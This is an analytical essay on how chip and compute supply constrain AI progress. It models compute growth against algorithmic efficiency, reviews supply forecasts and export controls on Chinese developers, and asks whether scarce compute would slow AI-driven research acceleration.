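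There is still a lot of room to make single training runs larger. The largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second at best. At 40% of that rate, it does about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take the equivalent of roughly 145,000 H100s. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. With half of them, it could have trained a model with about six times as much compute as Grok 4 in the same time, but it would have had to postpone much of its other research.

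### Do faster chips help?

Growth rates in H100-equivalents already include faster chips, so it would be a mistake to add them again as a separate reason for optimism.

However, H100-equivalents may undervalue new chips for some kinds of work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used chip sales and an index of how well each chip runs AI agents to find that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have faster memory and better connections, which matter a lot when a model reads long documents and writes one token at a time.

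This helps training too. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts, and producing the attempts uses most of the computing power. Compute for this kind of training has probably been growing faster than the 2.6-fold figure. A memory shortage could erase some of the gain, as it did when Nvidia lowered the memory speed it had promised for Vera Rubin.

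### Do better algorithms make up for scarce chips?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares two ways researchers measure algorithmic progress: how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one, and how much more capable models become for the same compute. Both are easy to get wrong. Suppose a model uses a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier. Extrapolated to a year, that is an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times, but the earlier model may just have been inefficient.

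*The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates, ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold, of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. At the low end, algorithms and chips contribute about equally to progress. At the high end, algorithms contribute so much that a chip shortage would hardly delay progress.

Better algorithms may not make up for slower growth in compute, because developers need compute to find them. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test promising ideas at increasing sizes, and most ideas fail. If compute grows more slowly, they can test fewer ideas, and algorithmic progress slows too.

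*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this reply with experiments on language models. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. The new experiments suggest that for small models, trained with about 10¹⁶ calculations, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law in the same period. Much of the progress appeared only because developers were also building larger models. At the scale of 2023's models, 72% of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it learns from.

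Some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms may depend on the growth of compute. Discovering a good algorithm can still take little compute. The Google team that introduced the transformer in 2017 trained its largest version on eight GPUs in three and a half days. The benefits became very large only when other teams had thousands of GPUs to use it on. A chip shortage would therefore probably limit what developers gain from a good idea more than it would keep them from having one.

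### A late chip and slower growth

If a new accelerator arrives three months late and production then continues as planned, the growth curve of compute shifts by three months and the delay gets no longer. Slower yearly growth in factory capacity flattens the curve, so the delay keeps increasing.

In the simple model above, the time needed to increase C × A by a factor K is

t = ln K ÷ (ln c + ln a)

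The table gives an illustrative example, with t in years for K = 1,000. The figures are assumptions, not forecasts.

| Yearly growth of compute (c) | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 2.5× | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 2× | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year delays a thousandfold gain in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by 1.1 years. If having less compute for experiments also slows efficiency growth from threefold to twofold a year, the delay doubles to 2.2 years. If efficiency instead grows 60-fold a year throughout, the delay is about two months. The delay is also longer for larger gains. With efficiency tripling each year, it is about four months for a tenfold gain and more than two years for a millionfold one.

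A late product causes much less delay. Suppose all new compute arrives d years late while algorithms improve on schedule. The milestone then moves back by

d × ln c ÷ (ln c + ln a)

With c = 4 and a = 3, a one-quarter delay sets progress back by 1.7 months. Blackwell's design flaw probably set it back by less, because older chips filled much of the gap.

It is still unclear whether growth in chip supply is slowing. Growth in new capacity appears to have fallen further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the apparent decline is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia, for example, had booked no sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026, but sold about $20 billion of Vera Rubin equipment in the following quarter. The supply of Google's TPUs also suggests there is no slowdown, since the computing power of those shipped by Broadcom doubled between Broadcom's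 second and third fiscal quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

The factories suggest slower growth in 2027, though. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is expected to grow by 54% that year, after 86% in 2026. If the computing power per packaged wafer improves by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, similar to the gain in performance per dollar, then output of new computing power could grow by a factor of

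1.54 × 1.3 ≈ 2.0 to 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3

This is a rough guess. Memory supply could keep growth below it, while Intel's packaging and better yields could push growth above it. The estimate makes the c = 2 row of the table a realistic possibility for the world as a whole, but the leading developers can stay above that row for a few years by taking a larger share of the chip supply.

### What a company expects if it loses its chips

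The progress of Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, may soon show how much AI progress depends on chip supply. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones. About 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Some Chinese developers have made up for this by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for the advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

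Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). In the simple model, with a = 3, the rate of progress halves if compute growth falls from fourfold a year to about 1.15-fold. A doubled gap is therefore about what the model predicts for a company whose compute almost stops growing while its algorithms keep improving.

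The agreement could be a coincidence. Moonshot would lose chips it already uses as well as future growth, and a company that depends on foreign chips has reasons to stress the damage. Moonshot might also put more into each model if it released them less often, in which case doubling the time between releases would not mean that progress had halved. Even so, Moonshot apparently expects to keep releasing models, which fits the view that scarce chips slow progress but don't stop it.

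### Earlier forecasts of chip supply

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, examined whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year, its rate at the time. It considered four constraints: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency (the delays as data moves through the model and between chips). For each one, it estimated what would be available by 2030 and calculated the largest training run that would allow.

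Epoch AI's 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations was likely to be feasible by 2030, an increase over GPT-4 similar to GPT-4's over GPT-2. Electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by chips. The report expected chip production to allow a run of about 9 × 10²⁹ calculations, using 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Latency would limit a run to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² calculations.

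Training compute has kept up with that forecast so far, growing about fivefold a year since 2020. The forecast level is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. Reaching it by the end of 2029 would require growth of 3.8-fold a year, or 3-fold to reach it by the end of 2030. Companies no longer publish the compute behind most of their leading models, so the largest run to date may well be bigger than Grok 4's. The study may have been wrong about which constraint would come first, because memory and packaging seem to have limited the industry more than electricity in 2025 and 2026.

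A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 58 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days at the same 40% efficiency. If the company doing it had 15% of the world's computing power and used all of it for the run, the world would need about 385 million H100-equivalents, 19 times the roughly 20 million that suppliers had sold by the end of 2025. The table shows when the world would reach that total.

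| Yearly growth of the world total | Date |
|---|---|
| 2.5× | early 2029 |
| 2× | spring 2030 |
| 1.6× | spring 2032 |

The forecast therefore still holds if growth in chip supply slows considerably, but not if that growth collapses. A longer training run, or one that used a larger share of the available chips, would bring the dates forward.

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, covered a shorter period. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, when the leading company would have 15% to 20% of it. That growth rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million had been sold by then and 12 million to 16 million were in operation, so the forecast was close. If the total sold grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will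 reach 52 million, compared with 41 million at Dean's growth rate. Despite the shortages, suppliers have so far slightly exceeded a forecast that many readers considered aggressive.

Forecasts for the next few years disagree more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that every major input can keep growing until the end of the decade, and lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the scaling of the six years or so after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. If "three to four times more slowly" refers to the logarithm of today's fivefold annual growth, compute would grow about 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, which is roughly what better chips would provide if training budgets stayed flat.

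The essay's prediction depends more on money than on factories. Suppliers can build more fabs if they have several years and customers who can pay. But each increase in spending is larger than the last, and AI companies will be able to afford it only if their revenue keeps growing very fast. Even if spending stopped growing, progress would not stop immediately. Epoch AI points out that constant spending still adds chips every year, and researchers can keep training new models on the ones they have. With compute growing 1.6-fold a year and a = 3, a thousandfold gain in C × A would take 4.4 years instead of 2.8.

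### Would scarce chips slow AI that does AI research?

All these calculations assume that algorithms improve at a steady rate. They could improve faster if AI takes over much of AI research. A developer could then run the equivalent of many thousands of researchers, who might improve the next AI, which would do still better research. People who study this possibility call such a sharp acceleration an intelligence explosion. It could happen much faster than chip production can expand, since a blank wafer takes 30 to 58 weeks to become a running accelerator and a new fab takes years to build. During a six-month burst of progress, developers would have little more than the chips already in data centres or on production lines.

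Economists describe the question with a production function. Let L be research work, done by people or AI, and C the compute available for experiments, both set to 1 today. Research output is then

Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily extra work can replace missing compute. If ρ is zero or higher, output can grow without limit as L grows. If ρ is negative, output has a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) however many AI researchers a company runs. At ρ = −1 the ceiling is only twice today's output. At ρ = −0.5 it is 4 times, and at ρ = −0.2 it is 32 times. A small change in ρ therefore decides whether scarce chips would stop an acceleration almost immediately or hardly matter for years.

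Nobody knows with confidence the value of ρ, which reflects how easily research work and compute can replace each other. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two could easily replace each other. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, the result reversed, and each was of little use without the other. These data may not be able to settle the question, because none of the companies has ever had far more researchers than its compute could keep busy.

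Chip supply could slow AI progress considerably because ideas need testing at a realistic scale, as the experiments on algorithmic progress suggest. AI systems that do research also need chips to run. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). That would rent about 43 H100s around the clock at $2.35 an hour each. The real number of chips is smaller, because list prices include a profit margin, but a company that runs more of these systems has fewer chips left for their experiments.

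However, good researchers get more from the same compute by choosing better experiments, making fewer mistakes and stopping runs that are going wrong. If algorithms become three times more efficient in a year, an experiment that must reach a given level of capability needs a third as much compute. Efficiency gains help less when researchers need to study the newest models, since those models keep getting larger.

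OpenAI's agents already do some of this work. They completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which can save compute directly, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These figures show that research takes less human labor than before, but they don't measure how much faster it is going, because a company may complete many more tasks and still have to wait for the same large experiments.

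Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. This is what one would expect if compute were the main limit. But a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so human attention may have been the limit instead. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) later reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. That help could have improved the latest models without yet making the overall trend measurably faster, but the two accounts are hard to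 reconcile fully.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose deliberately slowing AI progress by limiting the share of compute that AI companies use to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for such research. Cutting that to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction, about as much as a leading developer's compute grows in a year, so a delay of around a year is plausible if progress depends mainly on compute. The delay would be shorter if AI researchers could keep improving algorithms with much smaller experiments.

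A chip shortage restrains AI progress less than such a cap, because it slows the growth of research compute without taking away what companies already have. A shortage would probably slow an acceleration driven by AI research, and might end it early if ρ is well below zero. It is unlikely to prevent an acceleration from starting, because the leading developers already have millions of H100-equivalents and can move more of them to research whenever they think it worthwhile.
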